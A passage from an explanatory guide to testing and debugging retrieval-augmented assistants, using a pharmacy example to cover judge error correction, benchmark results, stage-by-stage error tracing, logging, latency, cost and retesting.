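where *p̂* is the share of answers that the judge marks correct, *q₁* is the share of correct answers it accepts, and *q₀* is the share of wrong answers it rejects. The formula requires *q₀* + *q₁* to be greater than 1.

Suppose the judge accepts 90% of correct answers and rejects 70% of wrong ones. In the example with 700 answerable questions, the measured share of wrong answers would fall from 32.2% to 20.7% with the checks, while the true share falls from 37.0% to 17.8%. The measured improvement is therefore only three-fifths of the true one. With checks, the judge marks 79.3% of the answers correct, and the formula gives the true figure of (0.793 + 0.7 − 1) / 0.6 = 82.2%.

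To estimate *q₀* and *q₁*, people must mark a sample of the same answers. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, a 95% interval narrower than ten percentage points requires about 200 marked answers. The judge may make different mistakes on different systems, so *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) advises against applying one set of error rates to all of them without justification. Judges can also favour models from their own family. To avoid this, Sainju and colleagues used Claude to judge answers from a GPT model, then repeated the scoring with Gemini.

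### How generators perform without separate checks

*EnterpriseRAG* provides a baseline for what a generator can do without separate checks on its passages. Miao and colleagues built 983 cases from their 491 questions, which covered six areas, including medicine, law and energy. The passages included irrelevant text in 447 cases, lacked the answer in 227 and contradicted one another in 309. Each question also came with an average of 8.4 instructions on matters such as format, citations and missing information. The table shows the best and worst of 13 models:

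| Test | Best | Worst |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses when the answer is missing | 42.7% (Claude Opus 4.5) | 6.6% (Qwen3-30B-Instruct) |
| Points out a contradiction | 44.3% (DeepSeek-R1) | 18.5% (GPT-4.1) |
| Follows every instruction despite irrelevant text | 26.8% (Qwen3-235B-Thinking) | 12.3% (Qwen3-8B) |

A model that does well on one test may do badly on another. Claude Opus 4.5 was the best at refusing but pointed out only 26.9% of the contradictions.

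The model that most often followed every instruction did so only 26.8% of the time, though it satisfied 83.8% of the instructions individually. Miao and colleagues see this gap as a sign that models struggle to combine instructions. But if a model had an independent 83.8% chance of following each of 8.4 instructions, it would follow them all only about 23% of the time, so the gap could mostly result from multiplying the individual probabilities. For a builder, the lesson is to put fewer rules in the prompt and enforce more of them in software.

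Instructions about contradictions were linked to better detection in all 13 models, but instructions about missing information were linked to a significant change in refusals in only two. Miao and colleagues did not assign the instructions at random, so other differences between the cases may have contributed. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. The results still support a separate sufficiency check, because even the best model answered more than half of the questions it should have refused.

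### Tracing an error to its stage

When the system gives wrong answers in the test, the builder needs to know which stage to repair. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Leung, Belbahri and colleagues, 2025) sorts errors into 16 types across the splitting, retrieval, reranking and generation stages. In one type, a passage loses the name of its subject. When asked why the Philippines is prone to typhoons, the paper's system missed the passage with the answer because it referred to the Philippines only as "the country".

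Their automated method assigns each wrong answer to a stage as follows:

1. If the generator received enough of the needed passages, the error arose in generation.
2. If the search found needed passages but the reranker dropped them, it arose in reranking.
3. If the source passages lack the question's key concepts, it arose in splitting.
4. Otherwise, it arose in retrieval.

Leung and colleagues ran a test system on 3,108 questions about finance, law and medicine, and an automated judge marked 832 answers wrong. The method attributed 239 of these to splitting, 262 to retrieval, 59 to reranking and 272 to generation. They reviewed 406 of the answers by hand and confirmed that 377 were wrong. The method's labels matched theirs on the stage for 57.8% of these and on the error type for 40.3%. The method attributed 122 errors to generation, while they attributed 93 to it. Its labels are therefore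 good enough to suggest where to look first, but someone should read a sample before rebuilding anything.

The labels led Leung and colleagues to split documents at sentence boundaries and give the generator more passages, which cut errors from 832 to 534. Generation errors rose from 272 to 288, possibly because some questions that had failed at an earlier stage now reached the generator with the right passages and failed there.

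This classification leaves out attacks and faulty documents, so it has no category for withdrawn guidance or planted passages. The following table adds those, and also draws on the checklist from LlamaIndex:

| Symptom | Failing stage | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The document has the answer, but no single passage makes sense alone | Splitting | Split at sentences or headings, and add the title to each passage |
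| A passage has the answer, but the search does not return it | Retrieval | Add keyword search, reword the query or retrieve more passages |
| The search returns the right passage, but the generator never receives it | Reranking or relevance grading | Adjust the threshold, or train on examples from the field |
| The answer comes from an old edition or is meant for another patient | Domain rules | Complete the missing fields and enforce them |
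| A new, unapproved document changes an answer | Source control | Withhold the document and find out who added it |
| The passages lack the answer, but the system gives one | Sufficiency check | Reset the threshold, and don't call the generator after a failed check |
| The passages contain the answer, but the reply is wrong | Generation | Change the prompt or model, and check the answer against the passages |
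| Scores drop for every question after an update | Index | Rebuild the index with the encoder that processes the questions |

### What to log

A builder can trace errors this way only if the system records each step. For every failed answer, LlamaIndex recommends recording at least the question, the retrieved passages, their scores, the version of the index and the final prompt. A pharmacy should record these for every reply, because nobody knows in advance which replies will be wrong, and customers may never report a false refusal.

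The log should also include each check's verdict, score, threshold and version, the reason for removing each passage, the reply, and the time taken. A builder can then replay the question and find the step that went wrong. Customers' questions may contain health information, so the pharmacy should restrict access to the log and delete old entries on a fixed schedule.

### Delay and cost

Checks vary greatly in speed. In *Not All RAGs Are Created Equal* (2026), keyword search took less than 10 milliseconds, while a reranker took 815 milliseconds and used about 12.8 gigabytes of graphics memory. In *Retriever-Free Retrieval* (2026), running a vector search and reranking its top 100 passages took a median of 3.3 to 14.3 seconds, depending on the dataset. These tests used different hardware and models, so a builder has to time the checks on the system that will run them.

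A check that calls a language model doesn't necessarily double the response time. In *EvidenT* (2026), extracting the relevant text before writing the answer raised the average time from about 10 seconds to 12, partly because the second call had much less text to process. The defence in *ReliabilityRAG*, which answers from each document separately and looks for contradictions, typically added less than a second because the calls ran in batches. Running calls at the same time reduces the delay, but the builder still pays for each call.

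According to *Practical RAG Evaluation* (2025), the cost of the generator's input is roughly proportional to the number of passages times their length. Keeping two of five 500-token passages reduces the retrieved text from 2,500 tokens to 1,000. But the grader has to process all 2,500 tokens first, so filtering saves money only if the grader is much cheaper than the generator.

Checking the final answer against long documents is harder to do quickly. *Fast and Faithful* (Liu, He and Liu, 2026) found that large models were too slow and costly for this in a live service, while small classifiers often missed evidence because they could read only part of the document. The paper introduces a checker that reads up to 32,000 tokens.

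The builder should report the delay for the slowest 5% of questions as well as the typical delay, since repeated searches can take far longer than a single one. The software also needs a rule for when a check runs out of time. For questions about doses, it should treat an unfinished check as a failed one. If it skips the check instead, the pharmacy could lose that protection on a busy evening without anyone noticing.

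### When to retest

Any change to the encoder, the splitting rules, a model, a prompt or a threshold requires running the full test on questions that were not used for tuning.

Smaller tests can run more often. LlamaIndex suggests running a question with a known answer after every release, and blocking the release if the index is empty, too small or built with the wrong encoder. When the pharmacy replaces a leaflet, it should confirm that the assistant gives the new dose and that the old leaflet no longer reaches the generator. It should also regularly take a fresh sample of live questions, because the mix of questions can change even when the system doesn't, for example during a winter flu outbreak.

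### What an assessor should ask to see

- The test questions, where they came from, and who decided which ones the collection could answer
- The share of live questions that the collection can't answer, and the date of that sample
- All four measures for the whole system, with counts and intervals, next to the results without checks
- Separate results for high-risk questions, such as those about doses
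- Each check's threshold, the reason for choosing it, and what happens when a field is empty or a check times out
- The automated judge's error rates, measured against human marks
- The complete log of one wrong answer and one false refusal
- The date of the last full test and a list of everything that has changed since
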